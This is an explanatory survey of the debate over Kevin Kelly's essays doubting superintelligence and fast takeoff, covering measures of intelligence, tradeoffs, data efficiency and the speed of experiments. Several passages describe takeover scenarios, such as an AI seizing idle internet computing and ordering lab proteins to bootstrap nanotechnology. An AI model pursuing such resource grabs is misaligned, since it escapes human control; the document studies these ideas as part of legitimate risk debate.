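# Replies to Kevin Kelly on superintelligence and fast takeoff

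## Kelly's two essays and the people who answered them

Kevin Kelly is an American technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine. In two essays, he argued that artificial intelligence will not become a superhuman mind that quickly remakes the world. He published the first, *Thinkism* (2008), on his blog, The Technium. The second, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, first appeared in the online magazine Backchannel, according to the Long Now Foundation, which Kelly co-founded. *Wired* published it on 25 April 2017 as *The AI Cargo Cult*. A few writers have answered him by name, most of whom think advanced AI could be dangerous. They disagree with him about whether "smarter than humans" means anything, how far thought can replace data and experiment, and whether his points, if sound, are a reason to stop worrying.

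A *superintelligence* is an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all the cognitive tasks that matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains", as quoted in Wikipedia's *Superintelligence* (2026). Neither definition requires the mind to resemble a human one or to have unlimited intelligence.

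An *intelligence explosion* is one proposed route to superintelligence, a feedback loop in which an AI system does AI research that yields a more capable system, which then does the next round of research better. *Fast takeoff* is the claim that AI would pass from roughly human level to far superhuman level within days to months, rather than many years. Its nickname, "foom", goes back to an online debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2008, within months of Kelly's first essay. Superintelligence could arrive through decades of ordinary engineering, without an intelligence explosion, and an explosion could be slow if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

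Kelly usually calls all of this *the Singularity*. In the version he takes from the novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, smarter-than-human AI builds still smarter AI, which solves technical problems so fast that nobody can predict what society will look like afterwards. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to an earlier essay by Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) explained that the metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point at which anything becomes infinite.

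### "Thinkism" (2008)

In *Thinkism*, Kelly concedes that he sees nothing in the universe or the human mind that would prevent people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one. He bets that it will emerge from Google, and he thinks it "very possible" that this will happen by 2045, the latest date for the Singularity in the account he takes from Vinge and Kurzweil. He then supposes that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on the web on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" happens the next day.

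Kelly criticises a scenario from "Why Work Toward the Singularity", an essay by the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the passage Kelly quotes, the new AI takes over all the idle computing power on the internet within hours. A few hours later it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, so it can predict the shape a chain of amino acids will take (DeepMind's AlphaFold program later did much of this for natural ones). It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that synthesise peptides, and two days later a courier delivers the proteins. When mixed, they assemble themselves into a tiny device that responds to sound, which the AI uses to build more advanced nanotechnology. According to Kelly, Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living long enough for such technology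 to cure death.

Kelly's diagnosis is "a confusion between intelligence and work". He cites another claim from the institute's essay, that even humans could probably overcome the difficulties if they had centuries to think. He calls the belief behind it *thinkism*, the idea that a lack of intelligence is the main thing holding back progress. Kelly replies that scientists need a great many experiments to find out how something works, because only experimental data can show which hypothesis is right. He argues that nobody will learn how cells age by reading and contemplating the existing literature, and that no AI will produce a working fusion reactor in a day by reflecting on past fission experiments. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

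Experiments also take what Kelly calls *calendar time*. A trial on living tissue needs days, months or years because cells metabolise at their own pace, however fast the experimenter thinks. Simulations help, and Kelly expects them to run fast, but somebody still has to check them against real processes that run at their normal speed.

Kelly hopes that a superhuman AI would significantly accelerate science, and he expects it to ask questions that no human would ask, but he rules out instant results. The protein scenario includes laboratory work and a two-day wait for the courier, but the first batch of proteins works. Kelly's objection applies here, since he holds that building prototypes and watching them fail is what takes the time. In 2008 he advised readers to relax. He said the Singularity would always look near, and one day people would notice that a super AI had come and gone without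 bringing immortality, though it had brought other benefits that nobody had foreseen.

### "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017)

The later essay, from 2017, opens with the question audiences most often asked Kelly after his talks: will AIs become so much smarter than people that they take all the jobs and resources and humanity dies out? He notes that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Max Tegmark, Sam Harris and Bill Gates thought something like this could very well happen. He argues that the fear rests on five assumptions with no evidence behind them, and he offers five "heresies" in their place.

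| Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already outgrowing human intelligence, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning |
| AI will become a general-purpose intelligence, as ours is | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs will not be either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain any emulation of human thinking in another medium |
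| Intelligence can grow without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are finite |
| An exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one of the factors in progress |

Most of the replies dispute the first claim, which Kelly begins defending with examples from animals. Zoologists can measure many kinds of cognition, but they have no single measure that would rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla, a cat and a dolphin by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a pocket calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that minds are bundles of different abilities. He fully expects AIs to exceed people on many of these, but he predicts that no single system will do everything better, just as no single machine, two centuries after the industrial revolution, outdoes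 an average person at every physical task.

Kelly bases his second claim on the engineering rule that nobody can optimise everything at once. A mind that does a bit of everything will be passable at each task but worse than a specialised tool. His third claim concerns the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that one universal computer can carry out any computation that another can. He points out that this equivalence assumes unlimited memory and time, which real machines lack, so a mind running on silicon will think differently from one running on living tissue. Engineers could try to copy the tissue, but he argues that the closer they get, the more sensible it becomes to have a baby instead, which takes nine months.

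Kelly makes two points under the fourth heading. The first is that temperature, speed and other physical quantities have limits, so intelligence presumably has one too, and he asks why human intelligence could not be that limit. He gives no evidence that the limit is that low. The second is that AI researchers he consulted had no measure of intelligence on which AI's performance was growing exponentially, though he does find exponential growth in the resources used to make the systems. When he asked Kurzweil about this, Kurzweil replied that adding each further level to an AI's hierarchy takes exponentially more computation and algorithmic complexity, so levels arrive one at a time. Kelly reads this as almost the opposite of an explosion.

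The fifth claim repeats the thinkism argument, much of it word for word, and adds two points. Kelly now argues that a simulation runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that a model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. He also applies the argument to AI research. Inventing a new kind of mind takes data, trial and error and odd lines of questioning, he argues, so a smart AI could not invent a smarter one by thinking alone. This second point matters more for fast takeoff than anything in the 2008 essay, which was about curing death and building nanotechnology and contained little about how AI gets better at making AI.

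Kelly changed his argument between the two essays. In 2008 he granted a "no-kidding smarter-than-human AI", and even bet on who would build it, but denied that it would change much by the following day. In 2017 he held that the phrase describes nothing. He is not entirely consistent about this, because his 2017 list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still, and so on. That is an intelligence explosion, and it makes sense only if "greater" means something. The two arguments are also independent. Giving "smarter than humans" a clear meaning would address the claim about dimensions, but showing that experiments can go much faster, despite limits such as the time cells take to divide, would need a separate reply.

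Near the end of the 2017 essay, Kelly makes two concessions. He writes that he could be wrong, because so little is known about intelligence, and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is "greater than zero", though he thinks it highly unlikely. He also shares the wider aims of OpenAI and of people who worry about AI, agreeing that engineers should build friendly AIs and work out how to give them values that match ours. He compares the risk to that of an asteroid strike, which justifies some precautions but should not govern policy on climate change or city planning.

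### Who replied

The earliest full-length answer to "Thinkism" is *Think Twice* (2013). It is probably by Michael Anissimov, a futurist blogger, though the copy that circulated from 31 January 2013 carries no byline. The writer argues that a superintelligence could learn more from less data and could speed up experiments. He is about as worried as he is hopeful. He thinks the Singularity may be the most important task facing his generation, because people who create a higher intelligence will want it on their side. He expects success to end scarcity, war and disease.

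The other replies all concern the 2017 essay. The blogger Kaura, who takes the risk from advanced AI seriously, answered it that same year. So did Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, whose *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* appeared on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Felten thinks machine intelligence will almost certainly surpass ours eventually, quite possibly within our lifetimes, but he does not think the Singularity is imminent. He objects to Kelly's logic, noting that all five heresies could be true and superintelligence could still exist. Because Felten is not chiefly a writer on AI risk and his post is not a warning, it is useful evidence that the objection does not depend on fear of AI.

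Sam Harris, the neuroscientist and author, raised his objections with Kelly when they spoke on Harris's podcast in July 2017. Kelly had named Harris in the essay as one of the people who find the takeover scenario credible.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, took up Kelly's first claim in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about how to keep control of machines more capable than ourselves. He is among the more worried of the five. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Nils Gilman (2026) recalls Russell telling him that the head of an AI company regarded a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best available outcome, because governments would not act on anything less. The opinion is the executive's, but Gilman considers what Russell told him "more or less the same thing" as the public warnings of AI researchers who fear for human survival.

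### Kelly since 2017

Kelly still disagrees with his critics. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), a memo he wrote in November 2024 and posted in August 2025, saying he thought it still held up, he repeats that intelligence is not a ladder and that AIs are many and alien. He writes that only the inputs to AI are growing exponentially, since each modest gain in reasoning takes exponentially more data and computing power. He accuses the "doomers" of hyping AI more than anyone, and he concludes that "we have time". When Gilman interviewed him in September 2026, he repeated his 2008 point that people recognise a singularity only in retrospect. His example was language, which no one announced as a singularity at the time. He also found it "kind of silly" to treat heaven on earth and human extinction as the only possible outcomes.

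Kelly has become less sure, however, about what intelligence is. *Without a theory of intelligence* (Kelly, 2026) lists things that nobody knows about intelligence, including whether it has one dimension or many. He had allowed at the end of his 2017 essay that a universal measure might be found some day, but in the new essay the uncertainty is the main theme. This weakens his first heresy, because if nobody knows whether intelligence has many dimensions, nobody knows that "smarter than humans" is meaningless for that reason.

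He has also changed his position on the *alignment problem*, which is how to make an AI's goals match what people want. In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, written before the 2017 essay, Kelly treated it as routine engineering. If people regretted an AI's decisions, they would change its algorithms, and they would have decades to learn how because AI was not improving exponentially. In August 2026 he described current alignment work as unscientific trial and error, and thought there was a good chance that real alignment would need a theory of intelligence that does not yet exist. This is much closer to the view of people who worry about AI, though it does not alarm him.

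His blog posts of 2026 also use the kind of comparison he had ruled out. In *Slop Style*, Kelly calls turning a technical paper into a good music video "a job for a superhuman", since it calls for a scientist, a composer, a lyricist, a choreographer and a cinematographer all at once, and he says a lone AI is doing it. In another post from that year, he writes that the computing power needed for a given capability has halved every eight months. That is an exponential improvement, though in efficiency rather than in the ability of the best systems.

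In the long run, he still expects many minds rather than one giant one. In *Swarm Intelligence* he imagines the world fifty years on, with AI as a kind of atmosphere made up of countless small minds, some as dim as insects and some mathematical geniuses. Together they form a superorganism more powerful than any of its parts, and no company or government can control it.

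## Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kelly's first claim is that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. In his CITP post, Felten left open whether intelligence has many dimensions, but denied that this would make the phrase meaningless. He gave the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who needs the separate skills of running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than Felten because each of them beats him at all of these skills.

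One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as good at every relevant skill and better at one or more. This comparison doesn't require a common scale for different skills, such as running and throwing. A machine that dominated people in this way would be smarter than humans in a clear sense, however many dimensions intelligence has.

Dominance is a demanding standard, though. Suppose two agents have ten unrelated skills and are equally likely to be better at each one. The chance that either agent wins all ten is 1 in 512. With twenty skills it is about 1 in 524,000. Professional fielders dominate Felten because fielding skills are related, and training and a good build help with most of them. A commenter on his post raised another difficulty. We know which skills make up centre fielding and can measure them, but we probably don't understand intelligence as well, so it would be hard to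 confirm that a machine had passed us on every dimension. Still, a concept can be hard to apply without being meaningless. Felten himself expected machines to pass us gradually, on more and more dimensions, with people staying ahead on others for a long time.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the dominance reply to Kelly and then says he does not need it. He writes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, and that short-term memory is an important dimension of intelligence. By Kelly's standard, then, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, and "smarter than a chimpanzee" is also meaningless. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, which survive only because we allow it.

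Russell's argument would hold even if the claim about chimpanzee memory were wrong. Kelly's own example of a squirrel that remembers for years where it hid its acorns would work equally well, because people still decide whether to cut down the wood it lives in. Kelly can keep his strict definition of "smarter", but he can't use it to decide whether to worry about a machine that is better than us at planning and engineering but worse at something else. Russell's comparison shows only that being better than such a machine at some things would not protect us from it, and gives no reason to expect that one will exist.

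In *Book Review*, a long post on *Human Compatible*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2020) admired Russell's treatment of his critics. Russell files what he considers the stupidest arguments under "Instantly Regrettable Remarks", and treats Kelly's slightly more gently elsewhere in the chapter. Alexander calls Russell's technique "proving too much", which means showing that an opponent's argument would also prove something absurd. He thinks Russell's severity is fair because Russell defends a much weaker claim than Bostrom does. Without assuming a fast takeoff or swarms of nanobots, Russell argues that if technology keeps advancing, AIs will at some point become smarter than humans, and that maybe we should worry about this. In Alexander's view, the counterarguments get "the contempt they deserve". That is too harsh on Kelly. His point about dimensions fails as a reassurance, but anyone who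 wants to say how much smarter a machine is, or how fast it is improving, needs a scale, and the comparison with chimpanzees does not provide one.

### Two proposed scales

AI theorists had proposed such scales about a decade before Kelly's 2017 essay, so neither is a reply to him. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky measured how strongly an agent steers the world toward outcomes it ranks highly. The calculation needs a set of possible outcomes and the agent's ranking of them. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. *Optimization power*, in bits, is then:

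−log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

An agent that achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. If it achieves only the 64th best, it scores 4 bits, because 1 in 16 outcomes are at least that good and 16 is 2 to the power of 4. Each additional bit halves the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

The formula has no term for memory, arithmetic or any other skill, so it leaves out Kelly's many dimensions. Readers pointed out some of its odd results in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. A village idiot who is told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more optimization power than Einstein. An AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads can score about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a vast structure around a star to make sure. A commenter named Toby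 compared two tasks that each call for ten million binary digits. In one, neighbouring digits must match, which leaves only two correct answers, all ones or all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the digits must encode a pleasant song. Far more strings do that, so success scores less, although writing a good song is much harder than repeating one digit. Yudkowsky answered that the measure compares an agent with random guessing, and that what impresses people is a more complicated quantity.

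The score, measured in bits, depends on which outcomes count as possible and how likely each would be without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit by assuming a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many domains, and he suggested measuring it by dividing the bits of optimization power by the resources used. Hanson objected that this made little sense. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably better designed. He still wanted resources to count, since otherwise natural selection, with billions of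 years and a huge number of trials, might look as intelligent as a human engineer. He allowed that he might have to settle for "a partial ordering among intelligences", which ranks some pairs of minds and leaves others unranked. So nine years before Kelly's essay, Yudkowsky had conceded that there might be no single scale of intelligence, but he could still say that some minds are smarter than others.

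The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from existing definitions and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. They limit the total reward in each environment to 1 and define the intelligence of an agent π as:

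Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Simpler environments therefore count for more. One with a 20-bit description has 1/1,024 of the weight of one with a 10-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a polynomial that fits all four numbers gives 58.

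Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this scale because it can only play chess. Kelly's pocket calculator would do badly for the same reason. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher than Deep Blue.

If one agent does better than another in every environment, it gets the higher total whatever the weights. Otherwise, which one wins can depend on the weights. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 on one task and 0.2 on another, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights, A wins by 0.55 to 0.5. If the second task counts three times as much as the first, B wins by 0.5 to 0.375. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the focus on performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that sets the weights. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson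 and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to every such weighting. They argue that for any model that gives a system a score, an about equally plausible model gives it a very different score. They add that without a scale for the vertical axis, nobody can say that intelligence itself is growing exponentially.

An agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't depend on how much computing it needs. No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test "is not straightforward". Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would score, but they suspected that the human score might not be very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

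Both proposals answer the charge that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, since each gives the phrase a definite meaning once someone has made the necessary choices. But their scales measure what a mind gets done, while Kelly was describing the abilities that make up a mind. He could accept either scale and still hold that minds come in many kinds. However, what a mind gets done is what matters for risk.

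### Tradeoffs and the human limit

Kelly's claim about tradeoffs needs no definition of intelligence. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel expanded on it on his blog. According to *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* (Kaura, 2017), Hoel pictures mental abilities as sliders, mostly linked so that raising one lowers others. He cites savants, who excel at one thing and struggle with others. He expects specialised systems to outcompete any broad intelligence, and thinks this is already happening to people: "It's the generalists who are being replaced."

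Kaura answers both Kelly and Hoel, arguing that the tradeoffs we see in people come mainly from biology. A larger brain uses more energy, gives off more heat and has to fit through a birth canal that cannot easily widen in an animal that walks upright. Smaller, more tightly packed neurons seem to help with complex information, but ours are already close to the size at which they start to fire at random. Evolution also shaped the brain for life in a group, where it can be smarter to be likeable and rely on other people's intelligence than to work things out alone. The designers of an AI can drop most of these requirements, so they can sacrifice a great deal else before they have to trade one useful skill for another.

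Human abilities also tend to be correlated, which is not what one would expect from Hoel's sliders. People who reason well tend to do well with language and spatial problems too, a pattern the psychologist Charles Spearman called the *g-factor*. *Universal Intelligence* notes that this is compatible with intelligence having several dimensions. Kaura adds that some savants function very well in general, which would be hard to explain if every gift came with a weakness elsewhere.

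The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Rich households tend to have both bigger houses and bigger cars, even though any household that spends more on its house has less left for a car. Similarly, good health might raise all of a person's abilities even if each brain still trades some abilities off against others. But on this explanation, more resources would improve every ability, and an AI isn't limited to the roughly twenty watts a human brain uses.

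Kelly and Hoel's principle shares its name with the *no free lunch* theorem in mathematics, which holds that all search methods perform equally when averaged over every possible problem. For example, if each of four closed boxes may or may not contain a prize, there are sixteen possible arrangements. If all sixteen are equally likely, finding a prize in one box gives no clue about the next, and no order of opening them is better than any other. But if prizes usually lie side by side, a searcher who tries the neighbours of a winning box will do better on average, though badly in the rare cases where the prizes are scattered.

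The real world has structure of this kind, since the past is a guide to the future. Yudkowsky made a similar point in passing in *Measuring Optimization Power*, describing the theorems as showing that thought is impossible in a universe of maximum disorder. If they applied to the problems we face, no amount of thinking would beat guesswork, which would rule out human intelligence as well as artificial intelligence.

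Resources are still limited, so a system built for one task can beat a system with the same computing power that must also do a thousand others. Kaura accepts that nobody can optimise everything. But this limit concerns general and specialised machines, whereas Kelly's conclusion is about machines and people. A general AI might lose to a chess program every time and still beat every human player. It could also run the chess program, much as a person uses a calculator. Kaura doubts that people could use specialised AIs to keep a general one in check, because we might not know which ones we needed, and the general AI would make better use of their outputs than we could.

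Kaura thinks the abilities that matter are those for predicting and influencing the world. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, may survive disasters that would kill all of us, but people could clear them from a square kilometre if they wanted to. Kaura admits that we do not know very well which abilities give this kind of control. Kelly could press this point, because it is hard to say how close any AI has come to having these abilities until somebody can list them.

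Kelly also suggests that humans may already be near the limit of intelligence. He is right that there is a limit, at least on Legg and Hutter's scale, where a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. But no computer could run AIXI, and we can't infer from its score how far below it people are. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post by the AI researcher François Chollet that could support Kelly's suggestion. Chollet regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so increasing it is like making a ball rounder, and at some point the ball is nearly round. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but considers the post "mostly wrong".

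Even if Chollet is right, a bound on that ratio would not limit speed. Kaura borrows from Bostrom the idea of a *speed superintelligence*, a mind that reasons no better than the smartest humans but runs several orders of magnitude faster. As Richard Kennaway observed in a comment on MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent. But this is no objection to speeding up a machine that already thinks as well as a person. Russell asks what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Kelly offered none, and evolution selected for reproduction, so there is no reason to expect it to have produced the best possible thinker.

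### The uneven abilities of current AI

People disagree about whether machine intelligence will turn out to be one thing or many. In a later essay that was not a reply to Kelly, Alexander defended treating intelligence as a fairly unitary ability, like physical strength, where different measures also correlate. *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* responds with a "Football Quotient", a score for football skill. One could calculate such a score without believing that a single faculty underlies the skill, and it might be of little use outside football. The post also raises the question of whether a language model is smarter than a self-driving car. Russell grants that comparing the "intelligence" of the Go program AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine is "quite meaningless".

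A comment on *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* attributes most of the progress of the past twenty years to more data and computing power, which might play the role of the g-factor in machines. If these raise many abilities together, AI skills are not independent, and the chance of dominance is much higher than 1 in 512. Kelly's own example from 2026, an AI that turns a technical paper into a good music video, fits this picture.

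Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the best recent case for Kelly's side, building on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider. They describe AI as *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns not found in people. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests and take in far more text than anyone could read. But they wrote in February 2026 that AI systems still struggle to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably or to perform feats of manual dexterity. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can also make an image classifier mislabel it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not think such errors prove a lack of general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not prove that people lack it, but they do not accept a high IQ score as proof of broad ability either. They expect people to keep an advantage at something as long as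 machines and brains have different designs, and they think a very powerful but uneven system is much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at virtually every intellectual task.

Kelly predicted something close to this in 2017, and Felten predicted it for the period before machines overtake us. It counts against the idea that AI advances along a single scale with a point marked "human". Kelly and Felten disagree about whether the gaps will last, and evidence from one year cannot settle that. Lists of weaknesses also go out of date quickly. Schneider gave counting as an example of a basic task that chatbots found hard, and the systems she named included Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023 that is a poor guide to those of late 2026.

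Russell's argument applies even if some gaps are permanent. A weakness in AI protects people only if the machine needs the missing ability and cannot get it from a tool or a human helper. Poor dexterity might protect people for a while, but a tendency to mislabel doctored pictures probably would not. Schneider warns that, because AI abilities are uneven, people might be caught off guard if they expect an AI that behaves just like them to arrive before superintelligence does.

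## How far thought can replace data and experiments

Kelly's argument about experiments, which he first made on The Technium in 2008, doesn't depend on what "smarter" means. *Think Twice*, the 2013 reply, splits the issue into two questions: how much data an agent needs to reach a conclusion, and whether it can run experiments faster than human scientists do.

### How much data a conclusion needs

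The writer begins the argument about data with a portrait of Napoleon that is only six pixels by seven. The writer estimates that it contains about 168 bits, at four bits (sixteen shades of grey) for each of its 42 pixels. In one study, half the people shown the portrait named him correctly. In another, the MIT neuroscientist Pawan Sinha showed people 12-by-14-pixel images of faces and other objects, and they recognised 75 per cent of the faces. Sinha found that a template of about a dozen simple relationships, such as the eyes being darker than the forehead, can locate a face. The writer suggests that scientific breakthroughs might also need less data than we think, if we had mental algorithms suited to them.

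But the people who recognised Napoleon already knew his face. Picking one face out of 4,096 familiar ones takes only 12 bits (2^12 = 4,096), so even a very poor picture can be enough. Someone who had never seen Napoleon could not learn from 42 pixels who he was. An AI that had read the scientific literature would also bring a lot of knowledge to a new observation, so the example partly supports the writer. But it shows how little data a mind needs to recognise an answer it already has, and Kelly was talking about questions such as how cells age, which he thinks nobody has answered yet.

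The historical evidence is better. According to *Think Twice*, the Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. The Assyrians had a lens about 2,700 years ago, and lenses were widespread by 1280, yet nobody saw a cell through a microscope until 1665. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen made the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze device of about thirty gears that showed the positions of the sun, moon and planets. Nobody built anything as complex for another 1,400 years. The writer thinks a genius alive at the right time could have made such advances much sooner.

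Another example, inoculation against smallpox, depends on a mistake about dates. The writer cites an Indian text from the 8th century, then dates the knowledge to about 750 BC and counts 2,550 years until Edward Jenner's vaccine of 1796. If the text is from the 8th century AD, the gap is about 1,050 years, and even that may be too long. *Two centuries of vaccination* traces the practice in China and India to the 17th century, though it probably began centuries earlier, while *Vaccines Through Centuries* dates the earliest methods to about AD 1000 and credits the Chinese. *Variolation Techniques, Medical Explanations, and Dissemination in Late Imperial China* compares the Chinese and Indian records and leaves open which country was first. Claims of ancient Indian priority have misled people before. An 1894 note, *Vaccination in India*, quotes a German scholar's view that a supposedly ancient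 Sanskrit passage on cowpox was an unskilful translation from a foreign source.

Vaccination also depended on the fact that cowpox protects people against smallpox, which nobody could have deduced from inoculation. Country people already suspected this, and Jenner tested it by infecting a boy with cowpox and exposing him to smallpox weeks later.

The balloon is harder for Kelly to explain, because cloth and fire were available long before anyone flew. But a list of late inventions chosen with hindsight can't show how common such cases are, and inventions can be delayed by more than a missing idea. The writer acknowledges that ancient Greece, with four or five million people, may have been too small to sustain the craft of making complex gears. The balloon does show that some discoveries are delayed by a missing idea rather than missing data, but it doesn't show whether a cure for ageing is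 one of them.

Yudkowsky made a much bolder claim about data in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story published some months before "Thinkism". On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern of bright and dim. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks. Physicists eventually suspect that the bits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. They have ten years to think before the next picture arrives, and after the third they understand much of the physics of the senders' universe. Humans later trick the senders into giving them internet access and order nanomachines from the senders' laboratories. From the first conversation on, this takes the senders three days and the humans half a billion years.

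Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". He accepts that, in theory, each extra bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits could therefore single out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses, and a webcam frame can have millions of bits. But he adds that a repetitive message carries no more information than a compressed version of it, and that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

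In 2023, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal showed how much these qualifications matter. The physicist agrees that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames, including that objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate, but says the returns then diminish quickly. Frame 21 adds little to the first 20, and a 400-megapixel camera is of little use in a dark room with the lens cap on.

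Gravity is especially hard to see in this way. According to Newton, all masses attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, it would move each apple about a billionth of a metre, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. (titotal's figure for the movement is about ten times smaller, apparently because it omits dividing the force by the apple's mass, but the correction doesn't change the conclusion.) On a webcam, the two apples fall side by side, which looks like evidence against attraction. To explain this with Newton's law, the AI would have to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times heavier than an apple lies out of view. It would be simpler to guess that the ground pulls equally on everything, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

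Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal says such an experiment "cannot be conducted by accident". The evidence that favoured general relativity over Newton's theory came from centuries of observations of Mercury and from photographs of starlight during a solar eclipse. titotal's post includes a picture of an apple and another of some grass, which titotal later reveals are computer graphics made without either theory of gravity.

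Some readers objected that a mind used to curved geometry might find general relativity about as simple as Newton's theory, and so would consider it from the start. They may be right, and even the spaceship supports their case, because Einstein started from the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same. titotal also grants that Yudkowsky may only have meant that the AI would invent the equations, as mathematicians invent geometries without a use in mind.

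But listing a hypothesis is different from having grounds to believe it. Evidence changes the odds between hypotheses A and B according to this rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

Let A be general relativity and B the rule that everything near the ground accelerates downwards at the same rate. At a webcam's resolution, both predict the same three frames of a falling apple, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the odds of A against B were 1 to 1,000 before the apple fell, they stay the same afterwards. Only an observation that the two hypotheses predict differently can change the odds.

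A long list of hypotheses is still useful, because an AI that knows the rival theories can work out which observation would distinguish between them. A real AI could also look up the physics, as titotal acknowledges. The humans in Yudkowsky's story do something similar when they read the aliens' physics papers and learn "far more from their experiments than they had", though the aliens had to do those experiments first.

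### Whether experiments can go faster

*Think Twice* proposes four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, make it smaller, run many in parallel, and choose better ones. To make experiments run faster, the writer suggests building chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes but work more quickly. This directly answers Kelly's point that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, but scientists would still have to check the imitation against real cells. The writer also argues that a cure for ageing might not require a full understanding of cells, since it might be enough to repair damage faster than it accumulates. That could make many experiments unnecessary, though somebody would have to test the repairs.

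Smaller experiments can save a lot of time in physics. The writer proposes dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Fall time grows with the square root of the distance, so a drop a million times shorter takes a thousandth of the time. Biology benefits less, because even if better sensors let an experiment use ten cells instead of a million, the cells still divide at their usual rate.

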